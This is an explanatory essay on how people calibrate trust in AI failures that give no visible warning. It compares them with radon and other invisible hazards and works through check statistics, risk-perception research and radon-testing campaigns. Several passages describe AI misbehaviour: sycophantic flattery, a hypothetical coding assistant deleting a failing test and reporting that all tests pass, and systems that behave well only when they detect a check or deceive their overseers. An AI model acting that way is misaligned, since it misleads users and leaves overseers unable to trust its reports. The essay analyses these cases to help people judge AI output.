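# How people calibrate trust in AI failures that give no perceptible warning

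## What calibrated trust means when a failure cannot be perceived

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into buildings from soil and rock, and breathing it for years raises a person's risk of lung cancer. It has no colour, smell or taste, so a house with a high level of radon looks and feels the same as a safe one. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT can also fail without any perceptible sign. If a homeowner asks it for the deadline to appeal a tax bill, it may give the wrong date in a sentence that is just as clear and grammatical as one with the right date.

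A failure is imperceptible when a person cannot tell it from success by looking. *Risk and Crisis Communication about Invisible Hazards* (Skotnes, Hansen and Krøvel, 2021) examines how Norwegian municipalities inform residents about radon, mould, asbestos and gas leaks, and points out that people who face such hazards must depend on information from third parties. People have lived with hazards like these for much longer than they have lived with AI. Before we can ask whether their experience with those hazards predicts their experience with AI, we need to define what it would mean to trust an AI system correctly when its failures cannot be perceived.

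### Trust and reliance

Engineers faced this problem well before AI assistants existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". In other words, she expects the system to do what she needs when she cannot fully check it. Reliance is acting on the system's output, for instance by posting the appeal on the date the assistant gave, and an observer can record it regardless of what the person says she trusts.

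Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. Lee and See describe examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Calibrated trust avoids both mistakes because trust and reliance rise and fall with the system's reliability on the task at hand.

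Calibrated trust depends on the task as much as on the system. Suppose an assistant is right on 98% of spelling questions and 86% of tax questions, and a user asks equal numbers of each, so it is right 92% of the time overall. If she expects 92% on both subjects, her trust matches the average but is too low for spelling and too high for tax. It lacks what Lee and See call specificity. They use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes levels of reliability. Someone who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution.

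The trust people report on questionnaires is a weak guide to what they do. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the research on automation and found that the correlation between the two across people was on average quite low. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a newer experiment with language models, the programs that generate an assistant's text, found a moderate correlation. Scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in advice-following. Measurement noise surely explains some of the rest. But people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes, and neither motive requires much trust in the answer.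 The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between how often people followed an AI's advice and how reliable they said it was. Students discussed two-option questions about science and logic with a language model instructed to argue for the wrong answer. After each of four conversations, they learned the correct answer. On a fifth question they still followed the model's advice 61% of the time, and afterwards they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. The fifth question was one they had felt least sure about, so they had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice. Even so, because there were only two options, the model's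 four wrong answers out of four gave them a reason to choose the option it argued against.

Counting how often people agree with a system doesn't show whether their trust is calibrated either. If the user and the assistant both start from the right answer, their agreement doesn't show whether the user relied on the assistant. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which avoided this problem by having participants answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. A switch from right to wrong shows over-reliance, and sticking to a wrong answer against correct advice shows under-reliance. But people usually ask an assistant because they have no answer yet, and having to commit to one first may make them more critical than they would be outside a study.

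### Why no sign appears

AI failures escape notice for different reasons, and the reason decides which check has a chance of working.

A silent error is an unintended wrong output that carries no sign of being wrong, such as the tax date. Language models present fabrications in the same fluent and often confident prose as facts, which makes the errors hard to detect, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe. To catch one, the user needs a source outside the conversation, such as the tax office's own notice.

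Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Suppose the homeowner mentions that she thinks the deadline is the 30th, and the assistant confirms it because she said so. The easiest way to check an answer is to compare it with what one already believes, but here that check gives false reassurance because her belief produced the answer. Asking again without mentioning the 30th would be a better test.

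Concealed misbehaviour is conduct that goes against what an AI system's users or developers want and that the system hides or leaves out of its account. For example, a programming assistant might delete a test its code keeps failing and then report that every test passes. The failed test would have warned the user, but the assistant withheld it. Asking the assistant for an explanation is little use, because the assistant also wrote the report. The user needs a record that the system did not write, such as a log of changed files.

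A user may not be able to tell deliberate deception from an honest mistake. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study were unsure whether the model's false claims came from malicious instructions or good-faith error, even when feedback had shown them that the claims were false. Someone who mistakes deception for error will probably not be cautious enough.

An instrument or an expert can often detect a failure that a user cannot perceive. A radon detector measures the gas, and a tax adviser would spot the wrong tax date at once. Other failures are invisible to everyone when the output arrives. Nobody can check a forecast of next year's house prices until next year, and there may never be a way to check advice about whether to leave a job. Ibrahim and colleagues count life choices and ethical judgments among the areas without clear benchmarks for a correct answer. Calibration means matching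 trust to a known reliability, so it has a clear meaning for the tax date, a meaning for the forecast only once the prices are known, and hardly any meaning for the career advice.

### How much a few checks can show

People calibrate their trust most easily through ground-truth feedback, which means learning soon after relying on an output whether it was correct. Householders get no such feedback about radon in daily life, and AI users often get none about the outputs they rely on. When they get none, they have to check the outputs themselves.

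If an assistant is wrong 8% of the time and its errors look normal, a user who checks nothing sees a perfect record, just as she would if it were wrong 1% or 30% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, and real rates vary widely by task.

Suppose she picks 20 answers at random and checks each one properly. Each is correct with probability 0.92, so all 20 are correct with probability 0.92^20, about 19%, and she finds at least one error with probability about 81%. If the assistant were wrong only 1% of the time, she would find an error in 20 checks with probability 1 − 0.99^20, about 18%.

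Even if all 20 checks turn out clean, the assistant may still make errors. Surgeons face the same uncertainty after a series of operations without a disaster. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that they use a rule from the statistician Hanley: after n cases without the event, one can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/n. This limit is the highest rate e that would still produce n clean cases 5% of the time, so (1 − e)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, e is about 3/n when the rate is small. The rule is meant for n above 30, but even at 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%. Twenty clean checks therefore do not rule out an assistant that errs 8% of the time. When Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no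 patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel, the upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

Finding an error also leaves the error rate uncertain. If 20 random checks find one error, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.1% to 25%.

These calculations assume random sampling, but people seldom check at random. They check what looks odd, which helps with ordinary mistakes but not with errors that look normal. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user had replied to a checkable answer, and found that users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers. Some of these users asked "Are you sure?", which relies on the system that produced the claim to check it, and only 1.33% of the answers contained an explicit web address to inspect. The transcripts do not record whether anyone looked elsewhere,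 so the true amount of checking could be higher.

The calculations also assume that errors are independent and that every check is perfect. If the errors cluster in tax questions, 20 correct answers about spelling don't show how common they are. If a check catches only half of the errors present, the chance that 20 checks expose the assistant with an 8% error rate drops from 81% to 56%, and the upper limit on the error rate after 20 checks that find nothing doubles to about 28%. Human checking may also get worse as systems get better, because inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this finding to the review of AI output. The whole calculation can fail if a system conceals misbehaviour, because a system that behaves well whenever it detects a check will pass any number of them.

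### When a check pays

Checking takes time, so calibrated trust cannot mean checking everything. Weather forecasters use a simple rule for the equivalent choice, whether to protect against a storm that may not come. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, set it out: act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. For a perfect check on an AI output, this means that the check pays when

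error probability × loss from an error > cost of the check.

Suppose a wrong answer takes an hour to fix and a check takes three minutes. At an 8% error rate, the expected loss without a check is 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 minutes, so checking saves time. At 1%, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes, so checking saves time only if a mistake would take more than five hours to fix.

| Error rate | Chance that 20 random checks find an error | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Loss above which a 3-minute check pays |
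|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 81% | 36 | 37.5 minutes |
| 1% | 18% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 | 50 hours |

For an imperfect check, the left side of the rule is multiplied by the share of errors the check would catch. At the 8% rate, a three-minute check that catches half of them saves 2.4 minutes on average, so it is no longer worth making. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) illustrates this with a curve on which the chance of catching an error is 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where s is the effort spent and α determines how quickly detection improves with effort. With α at one half, one unit of effort catches half the errors, three units catch three quarters, and nine units catch nine tenths.

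Applying the rule requires knowing the error probability, but a user who has never checked has seen no errors. If she takes this as evidence that the probability is close to zero, she will conclude from the rule that she shouldn't check, and she will continue to see no errors. Checking lets her estimate the probability as well as catch mistakes, so an hour of 20 random checks can be worthwhile even when few of them would be justified individually.

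### Hits, misses and false alarms

A warning can direct checks to the answers that need them. A hit is a warning on a wrong answer, a miss is a wrong answer with no warning, and a false alarm is a warning on a correct answer. How useful a warning is depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all answers, flagged or not, that are wrong.

Suppose 80 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a warning flags 60 of them, misses 20, and also flags 92 of the 920 correct answers. A flagged answer is then wrong 39% of the time. If only 1% of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the warning's hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, it would flag seven or eight wrong answers and 99 correct ones, so a flagged answer would be wrong only about 7% of the time.

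Most of the flags are false in both cases, but by the rule for checking they are still worth heeding. If an error would lose an hour, a 7% chance of error is an expected loss of 4.2 minutes, which is more than the three minutes it takes to check. Roulston and Smith make the same point with Aesop's shepherd boy. They price the villagers' run up the hill at $60 and the sheep at $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely. As many as nine in ten of his cries could then be false, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three.

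If people stop responding in this way, warning at the calculated threshold can do less good than warning less often. Roulston and Smith analyzed a simple case in which all forecast probabilities are equally common and the share of people who respond equals the probability threshold for issuing a warning. The best threshold is then about 58%, even when responding costs almost nothing.

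## What theories of risk and learning predict

Two kinds of psychological research seem to disagree about hazards that nobody can perceive. Surveys of how risky people find particular hazards suggest that invisibility makes a hazard more alarming. Laboratory experiments on learning from experience suggest that people who never notice any harm will stop guarding against it. Anyone who wants to predict how people will treat imperceptible AI failures has to resolve this disagreement first.

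### How people rate hazards

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people to rate the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. Participants also rated each one on nine qualities, such as how new its risks were and how much people dreaded them. Many of these qualities were correlated, so the researchers could reduce them to two dimensions. Dread risk describes harms that seem terrible, catastrophic and likely to kill. Unknown risk describes harms that are new, delayed and poorly understood, and later studies added harms that people cannot observe. A wrong answer from an AI assistant fits much of the description of unknown risk, because the user can't see the error, the technology is new, and the damage may come weeks later.

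Dread influences laypeople's risk ratings far more than unknown risk does. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, reported that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Scores on unknown risk tended not to correlate highly with rated risk. Experts' ratings followed annual deaths and depended on neither dimension.

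Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans and found nearly the same ranking of risks. Food colouring shows that unknown risk can have little effect on how risky something seems. Participants rated its dangers as the least known to the people exposed, and its harms as slower to appear than those of any other item except X-rays. Yet its average risk score was 17, tied for the lowest of the 30 items. Nuclear power, which scored highest on dread, received 64, second only to handguns at 77. An ordinary AI error, such as a wrong date in a fluent answer, is probably closer to food colouring than to nuclear power.

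Unknown risk matters more once something has gone wrong. Slovic and his co-authors found that an accident seems more serious when people take it as a sign of worse to come, and that this "signal potential" rises with both dread and unknown risk. A small accident with a poorly understood technology can therefore cause great alarm. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor often have large social and economic effects. They argued that a technical estimate of harm has to be combined with the psychology, social setting and culture of the people who hear about the event.

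Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, expressed a similar idea as a formula in EPA Journal's *Risk Communication* (1987), defining risk as the sum of hazard (the death rate) and outrage (everything else that alarms or angers people). He compared a danger that kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country with one that has a one in ten chance of killing everyone in a neighbourhood of 5,000 in the next decade. Both would kill an average of 50 people a year, but he thought people would probably accept the scattered deaths and certainly refuse the threat to the neighbourhood.

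Some sources of outrage have little to do with physical harm. *Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (Sandman, 1991) lists moral relevance, untrustworthy sources and an unresponsive process among the things that make a hazard seem risky. An AI assistant's error about a homeowner's tax date has few of these features, since she chose to ask and nobody meant to mislead her. If the company behind the assistant had known about such errors and kept quiet, she would have much more reason to be outraged by the same error.

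### What people learn when nothing seems to go wrong

Surveys describe a hazard to the people who rate it, but in daily life people usually have to learn about hazards from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested whether this makes a difference by giving 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. In one, a student could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32 points, with no loss otherwise. The second option is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Half of the students read these odds. The others had to discover them by clicking two buttons, one for each option, as many times as they liked before choosing. Each click showed an outcome drawn at random from that option.

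Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. The other five choices followed the same pattern. People who learned from experience acted as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were, while those who read the odds acted as if such outcomes were more likely.

One reason is that the students stopped early, typically after about seven clicks on each button. An event with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws. Across all six choices, 78% of the students who clicked saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. All 12 who had seen the 32-point loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only six of the other 13 did. Recent draws also carried more weight, and a rare event is unlikely to be among them. The later half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59%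 for the earlier half.

Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that unlucky samples might fully explain why people underweight rare events, without any bias in how they weigh what they have seen. Barron and Ursino (2013) replied in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. The cause matters for gambles because more draws would correct unlucky samples but might not correct a bias. More use of an AI assistant may correct neither, because users often don't see whether an answer was right, whereas the students saw the true result of every click. Suppose that 8% of answers are wrong and a user notices one error in ten. The user then has an 85% chance of noticing no errors in 20 answers, and a 45% chance of noticing none in 100.

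Hertwig and colleagues used the difference between reading about a risk and experiencing it to explain why parents and doctors sometimes disagree about vaccines. A parent may read that a vaccine causes seizures in one child in 14,000, while few doctors have ever seen a case. By the same logic, someone who has read about an AI system's errors may be warier of it than someone who uses it every day.

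Uneventful experience can also make people think they are personally safe. Slovic and colleagues noted that the great majority of people believe they drive better than average, and they cited the psychologist Neil Weinstein's finding that most consider themselves more likely than average to live past 80. Bad drivers who speed and follow too closely still make trip after trip without a crash, and they see in the news that accidents happen to others. An AI user who has noticed no errors in the answers she gets may read about errors in other people's and conclude that she asks better questions.

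### Why people fear invisible hazards and still neglect them

Invisibility seems to increase fear. According to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list that Slovic reviewed, people fear a risk more when it is hard to understand, and more still when it is invisible. Sandman wrote in the EPA Journal that the undetectability of most carcinogens adds to dread. But he pointed out that millions of Americans who worried deeply about toxic waste chose not to test their homes for radon, although radon almost certainly killed more people than all the country's official toxic waste sites.

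These observations are compatible because answering a survey question takes less than deciding to test one's home. Survey respondents are told what the hazard is and asked how dangerous it is to society, and answering takes almost no effort. To protect themselves, people have to think of the hazard unprompted, believe that it applies to them, and spend time or money on it. When the hazard is invisible, nothing reminds them of it. Slovic and his co-authors demonstrated how easily people overlook what is missing by showing them a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. People who saw a version with half of the causes removed judged it about as complete as others judged the full version. Car mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as bad at noticing the gaps.

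Even people who think of a hazard may decide it is too unlikely to bother with. When Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein wrote in 1985, fewer than 20% of American motorists wore seat belts. A fatal accident occurred only about once in 3.5 million trips, so the belt hardly seemed worth fastening on any one trip. Over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, though, a driver had a 1% chance of dying and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. Participants who considered the lifetime figures responded more favourably to seat belts. Small risks from AI would add up in the same way. If one answer in 10,000 caused serious harm, a person could reasonably ignore the risk on any single question, but someone who asked ten questions a day for five years would have about an 84% chance of being seriously harmed at least once.

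Risk ratings don't reliably predict other answers in the same survey. In a 1978 survey, the riskier people thought an activity was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in two groups. When Fox-Glassman and Weber asked again, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant. Their participants gave handguns the highest risk score but on average considered that risk about acceptable. The two samples differed, so the change may not reflect a shift in the whole population. Still, if a high rating doesn't show that people want a risk reduced, it can hardly show that they will act to reduce it. A survey in which people say they worry about AI is therefore weak evidence that they check its answers.

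### How liking and trust replace evidence

People who have little evidence about a hazard may rely on their feelings about it. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that people who judge an activity to be high in benefit tend to judge it low in risk, and that both judgments depend on their overall evaluation of it. In reality, risky activities tend to bring large benefits, because societies seldom tolerate ones that are dangerous and useless.

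Judgments of risk and benefit could also be linked because people calculate a net value and report it for both. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this explanation by reducing the time for calculation. They asked 54 psychology students to rate 23 items, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds per rating. If feeling produces the link, time pressure should strengthen it. The average correlation between an item's rated risk and benefit was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and close to zero without it.

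The effect has limits. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) repeated the earlier research in two larger studies. It again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and benefit, but telling people that a technology had few benefits did not change how risky they thought it was. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between the two across their 30 items, but they asked separate groups to rate risks and benefits, so one person's liking for an item could not affect both ratings.

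The most direct application to AI is sycophancy. An assistant that tells a user her flawed business plan is excellent pleases her while misinforming her. If she judges the risk by how she feels, the flattery makes her less alert to the error. Someone in a hurry should be even more vulnerable.

People who cannot perceive a hazard can still judge the institutions that are supposed to control it. According to Nieman Reports, people are less afraid when they trust those who inform them about a risk, the company that exposes them to it, and the agencies that should protect them. Relying on this trust is sensible when the institutions are honest and competent, but it makes fear depend on reputation. People may be too relaxed about a serious hazard because they trust the company, or become frightened after a scandal even though the hazard has not changed. Few AI users can evaluate a model themselves,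 so many will have to judge it by the company that made it or by the assistant's manner.

### Five predictions for AI

The theories draw on studies of floods, cars, nuclear power and laboratory gambles, so applying them to AI is an inference. Applying them this way gives five testable predictions.

1. Without feedback, reliance stops tracking reliability. An unchecked system looks reliable whatever its error rate, so people should rely on good and bad systems to a similar extent. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments: participants adjusted their reliance to the AI's reliability when they learned the correct answers, and showed no significant adjustment when they did not.

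2. General warnings change little unless people also get a result for their own case. A notice that an assistant can make mistakes conflicts with a user's apparently clean record and lets her assume that the mistakes happen to others. It also gives her no reason to check one answer rather than another. A flag on a particular answer avoids these problems. If a general notice reduced the acceptance of wrong answers as much as specific flags did, this prediction would be wrong.

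3. People under-notice failures that please them. They should miss more errors in answers that flatter or agree with them than in unwelcome answers whose errors are equally hard to spot.

4. Disclosure that involves blame or intent can produce overcorrection, in which people reject even outputs that are correct. Some loss of trust is justified when a system has hidden a failure, because its apparently clean record then means less. To show overcorrection, a study would have to find that people reduced their reliance even on tasks where they had good evidence that the system still worked.

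5. Frequent false alarms erode people's response to warnings. Hertwig and colleagues did not study alarms, but small samples and recent events should affect alarms as well. If 7% of flagged answers are wrong, someone who checks seven flagged answers has a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong with any of them. She may then ignore the eighth flag, even if the cost of an error makes it worth checking.

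These theories predict that fluent answers and uneventful use encourage over-reliance, while a scandal encourages under-reliance. The same person could say in a survey that AI frightens her, accept its answers all week, and abandon it after reading about a cover-up.

### Calibration debt

AI researchers have also made a version of the first prediction. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much independent evidence says they should. They expect this mismatch to grow when fluency, speed and convenience replace verification. Each satisfactory use encourages a little more reliance, and severe failures are too rare to correct it. An organisation may discover the mismatch only when an important decision goes wrong.

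Kasneci and Kasneci propose measuring the weighted gap between actual and warranted reliance across a set of audited decisions. If staff accepted 190 of 200 AI recommendations and an independent review concluded that they should have accepted only 170, the unweighted gap would be ten percentage points. The measure counts only positive gaps, so it would miss staff who reject good advice. Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest periodically mixing in test cases, without telling staff, to find the errors that staff accept.

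The first prediction is only that reliance will stop following reliability. Calibration debt is the further claim that reliance will rise. Kasneci and Kasneci offer no new data, and their graph of rising reliance is only a sketch. Jones and colleagues saw limited evidence that reliance increased from one trial to the next, but their experiments covered a handful of conversations, so they cannot rule out a slow increase over months of routine use.

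### Where the comparison could fail

AI errors vary by version as well as by task. A householder can learn something about her house from one radon test, but an update can make a test of an AI assistant obsolete. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis, estimates the value of knowing a system's reliability on each task, which equals the losses users could avoid by not using the system where it does more harm than good. In the model, this value shrinks as the system becomes more reliable. Users err by trusting AI too little as well as too much. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* points out that pessimistic users avoid some harmful delegation but also lose gains from using AI. A general lesson in caution drawn from radon could lead users to lose the same gains.

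AI also gives its users an immediate benefit. A user gets an answer at once, and checking it uses up some of the time she saved. Radon has no benefit, so a householder who fixes a radon problem gives up only money and effort. If perceived benefit lowers perceived risk, evidence from radon will understate how much people over-rely on AI. Well water that contains arsenic is a closer match in this respect, because people need the water.

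A more serious difficulty is that an AI system may adapt to its tests, whereas radon levels do not change in response to being measured. Kasneci and Kasneci review stress tests in which models deceived their overseers or exploited gaps in how researchers scored them, and conclude that good behaviour under one kind of oversight may not carry over to another. This weakens the second prediction in particular, because a test result for a specific case can align trust with the real risk only if the system behaves the same way after the test.

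Finally, AI failures have no measurable dose. A laboratory can report radon as a concentration, which a householder can compare with the level at which the authorities advise repairs. The nearest equivalent for AI is a benchmark score, but *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for adjusting users' trust while a system runs, warns that such a score measures general capability rather than capability on the task at hand. In the testbed's logs, every session began with the user appearing to trust the system too little, before any messages were exchanged, because of a mismatch between an objective score for the system and an uncertain estimate of the user's trust. Experimenters can avoid this problem by asking questions with known answers and counting how often people accept wrong answers, but this excludes questions without known answers, such as whether to leave a job.

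## How people responded to radon and to reactor accidents

People cannot sense ionising radiation, the kind with enough energy to damage DNA, whether it comes from radon in the soil under a house or from a damaged reactor. Yet most householders have never measured the radon in their homes, while about 140,000 people left the area around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after its accident in 1979. Something other than invisibility must explain the difference.

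### Knowing about radon and leaving it alone

Surveys suggest that 7–10% of households in the United States, Canada and Europe have tested for radon (Timmons and Lunn, 2023, *Behaviourally-informed household communications increase uptake of radon tests*). The true share may be lower, because people who have tested are probably more willing to answer questions about radon. Testing rates can rise where radon gets publicity. Weinstein and Sandman (1992), in *A Model of the Precaution Adoption Process*, reported that 6.6% of homeowners in and around what was then thought to be New Jersey's riskiest area had tested or started a test in 1986. About three years later, the figure was 22% in a statewide survey that included extra homes from risky areas.

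Ignorance explains little of people's failure to act on radon. *Placing Risk Between Panic and Apathy* (Russell, 1988) describes two surveys that Weinstein and Sandman carried out for New Jersey in 1986. Even in high-risk areas, most people had heard of radon and understood the danger but had no plans to act. "We did not find ignorance. We found apathy," Sandman told Russell. *Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon* (Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz, 1987) also reported that apathy was the most common response. The price of a test is not the main obstacle either. *Radon Risk and Remediation* (Hevey, 2017) cites a study in which fewer than 40% of residents in a high-radon area accepted a free test.

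New Jersey officials had worried that people would panic about radon because it involved radiation, cancer and a problem that was hard to fix, according to *Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* (1989). The state's environmental agency set up a telephone hotline and sent speakers when local authorities asked, but it did not write to all homeowners in the riskiest areas until November 1988.

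### The stages between hearing and testing

Most theories of health behaviour combine a person's beliefs into a single score for how likely she is to act, and anything that raises the score should bring her closer to acting. The precaution adoption process model, which Weinstein developed with Sandman, holds instead that people pass through distinct stages and that a different obstacle blocks each one. For radon, the stages are:

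1. Unaware: she has never heard of radon.
2. Unengaged: she has heard of it but has never thought about testing her own home.
3. Undecided: she is thinking about whether to test.
4. Decided not to act: she has concluded that she doesn't need a test. This stage lies off the path to action.
5. Decided to act: she means to test but hasn't yet.
6. Acting: she tests.
7. Maintenance: she keeps the precaution up. This matters more for a diet than for radon, where one test is often enough.

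People who act usually go through stages 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 in that order. They can pass through a stage quickly or slip back to an earlier one.

Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues (1998), in *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change*, tested the model in Columbus, Ohio, where 64–75% of homes had radon above the level at which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends repairs. They first telephoned residents to find out which stage each had reached. Among eligible homeowners, only 3.8% had never heard of radon. About 29% had already tested, 8% planned to, 18% had decided against it, 20% were undecided and 21% had never thought about testing. A campaign to make people aware of radon would therefore have told few of them anything new. A notice that an AI assistant can make mistakes has the same weakness if most users already know this but have never thought about checking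 the answers they get.

Everyone who joined the study watched a six-minute introduction to radon. The researchers kept those who were then undecided about testing or had decided to test, and randomly assigned them to one of four conditions. One group watched a video about high radon levels in Columbus homes. Another watched a video on how to choose, buy and use a test kit, and received an order form offering kits from $7. A third group got both videos and the form, and the fourth got no further video. The two starting stages and the presence or absence of each video made a 2 × 2 × 2 design with eight groups. Nine or ten weeks later, the researchers telephoned participants to ask whether they had ordered a test. The final analysis included 1,897 people.

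| Second video | Undecided people who decided to test or ordered one | Undecided people who ordered a test | People already planning to test who ordered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Local risk | 41.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| How to test | 36.4% | 10.1% | 32.5% |
| Both | 54.5% | 18.7% | 35.8% |

The risk video helped undecided people make up their minds, but on its own it did not lead them to order tests. It also did little for people who already planned to test, whereas the how-to video and form quadrupled their orders. The risk video did raise perceived risk in both groups, from about 2.3 to 3.4 on a five-point scale, so measuring only perceived risk would have made it look very successful.

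If the stages are real, an undecided person has to decide to test and then order a test, and the chance of doing both should be the product of the chances of each step. Among people shown both videos, 54.5% of the undecided at least decided to test, and 35.8% of those who had already decided ordered a test. The product is 19.5%, close to the 18.7% of undecided people who ordered one. However, the researchers made this calculation after seeing that the how-to video also persuaded undecided people, and they acknowledged that they had not proved that distinct stages exist. Their sample was also easier to persuade than most, since 77% were college graduates and nobody in it had decided against testing.

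People also discounted the risk to themselves. The video put the share of local homes with high radon at 73%, but viewers estimated, on average, a 54% chance that their own home had it. The video raised their estimates of their neighbours' risk more than estimates of their own, which widened the gap between the two.

Weinstein and Sandman describe an earlier experiment in New Jersey which suggested that warnings about local risk do not persuade people to buy radon tests. Researchers telephoned and wrote to 647 homeowners. They warned half of them that radon was a particular danger where they lived and that their homes might well have too much of it. They thanked the other half and promised them general information. Both groups got an order form for a $23 test, and about 15% of each group ordered one.

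### A better letter and a voucher for new parents

Timmons and Lunn worked with Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency to send letters offering a free radon test to 3,500 randomly chosen households in high-radon areas. Of the households that received the agency's standard letter, 22% asked for a test, compared with 33% of those that received a rewritten letter. The rewritten letter told householders that the agency had "reserved" a test for them, gave the risk as one home in five, set a deadline for replying and used a fifth fewer words. Because the researchers made all these changes at once, the trial cannot show which of them raised the response.

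Timmons and Lunn also tested changes to the mailing. When the letter came in a redesigned envelope, 30% of households made requests, compared with 33% for the original letter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the envelope also contained a map of radon risk in the county, 26% did. The evidence that the map reduced requests is weak (p = 0.077), but it clearly didn't increase them. Householders who got the map and replied did so faster, after a median of seven days rather than 11. Timmons and Lunn suggest that finding one's home on the map took effort, so people who put it off never came back to the letter. If they had stopped counting replies after two weeks, they might have concluded that the map worked best.

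Since 1996, Pennsylvania has supplied maternity hospitals with radon guides and vouchers for free tests because new parents are thought to be unusually alert to dangers at home. *Increasing Residential Radon Testing Through Outreach to Families of Newborn Children* (Pillay, Ray and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospitals delivered 3.1 million babies from 2002 to 2023 and parents requested 24,165 kits, or 0.8% of births. This rate understates parents' interest, because hospitals ordered only 462,884 information packets and may not have handed out all of them. Still, requests came to only about 5% of the packets ordered, and parents may not have used every kit they requested.

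Parents returned 47.7% of the radon test kits they had asked for. Of the 10,967 valid results, 41.8%, or around 4,600 homes, were above the EPA's action level of 4 picocuries per litre (about 150 becquerels per cubic metre). Nobody knows how many of those families fixed the problem, because the state dropped its follow-up survey after it was judged an invasion of privacy in 2011.

### What people do with a high reading

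Many people do nothing even after a test shows a high level of radon in their home. Hevey cites an international review which found that only about one in five households with a dangerous level fixes the problem, though the proportion varies widely between countries.

*Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* followed 141 of the most motivated homeowners in New Jersey, who had all tested voluntarily, found more than 4 picocuries per litre and asked the state for a second test. They scored 85% on a quiz about radon, and many of those interviewed kept a file of newspaper cuttings about it. By July 1986, 19% had finished or begun repairs, 43% planned to, 27% were undecided and 11% had decided against it. Not all of the homes needed repairs, but 74% had basement readings at or above the action level.

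Homeowners' reactions barely followed their radon readings. People at ten times the action level were no more likely to plan repairs than people just above it, and distress was not significantly related to the amount of radon. Only 13% thought their radon was riskier than smoking a pack of cigarettes a day, although by the EPA's figures it was for 35%. Many found a result in picocuries almost meaningless and wanted to hear what other people with similar readings had done. Their neighbours were little help, since some were indifferent ("Everything gives you cancer") and others were angry because they feared for the value of their own homes.

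Two years later, the researchers contacted 123 of these homeowners again. Most had done something by then, and those with higher readings were more likely to have acted. The government was now giving firmer advice and more contractors knew how to do the work, so some of the apparent apathy in 1986 was probably uncertainty about what to do.

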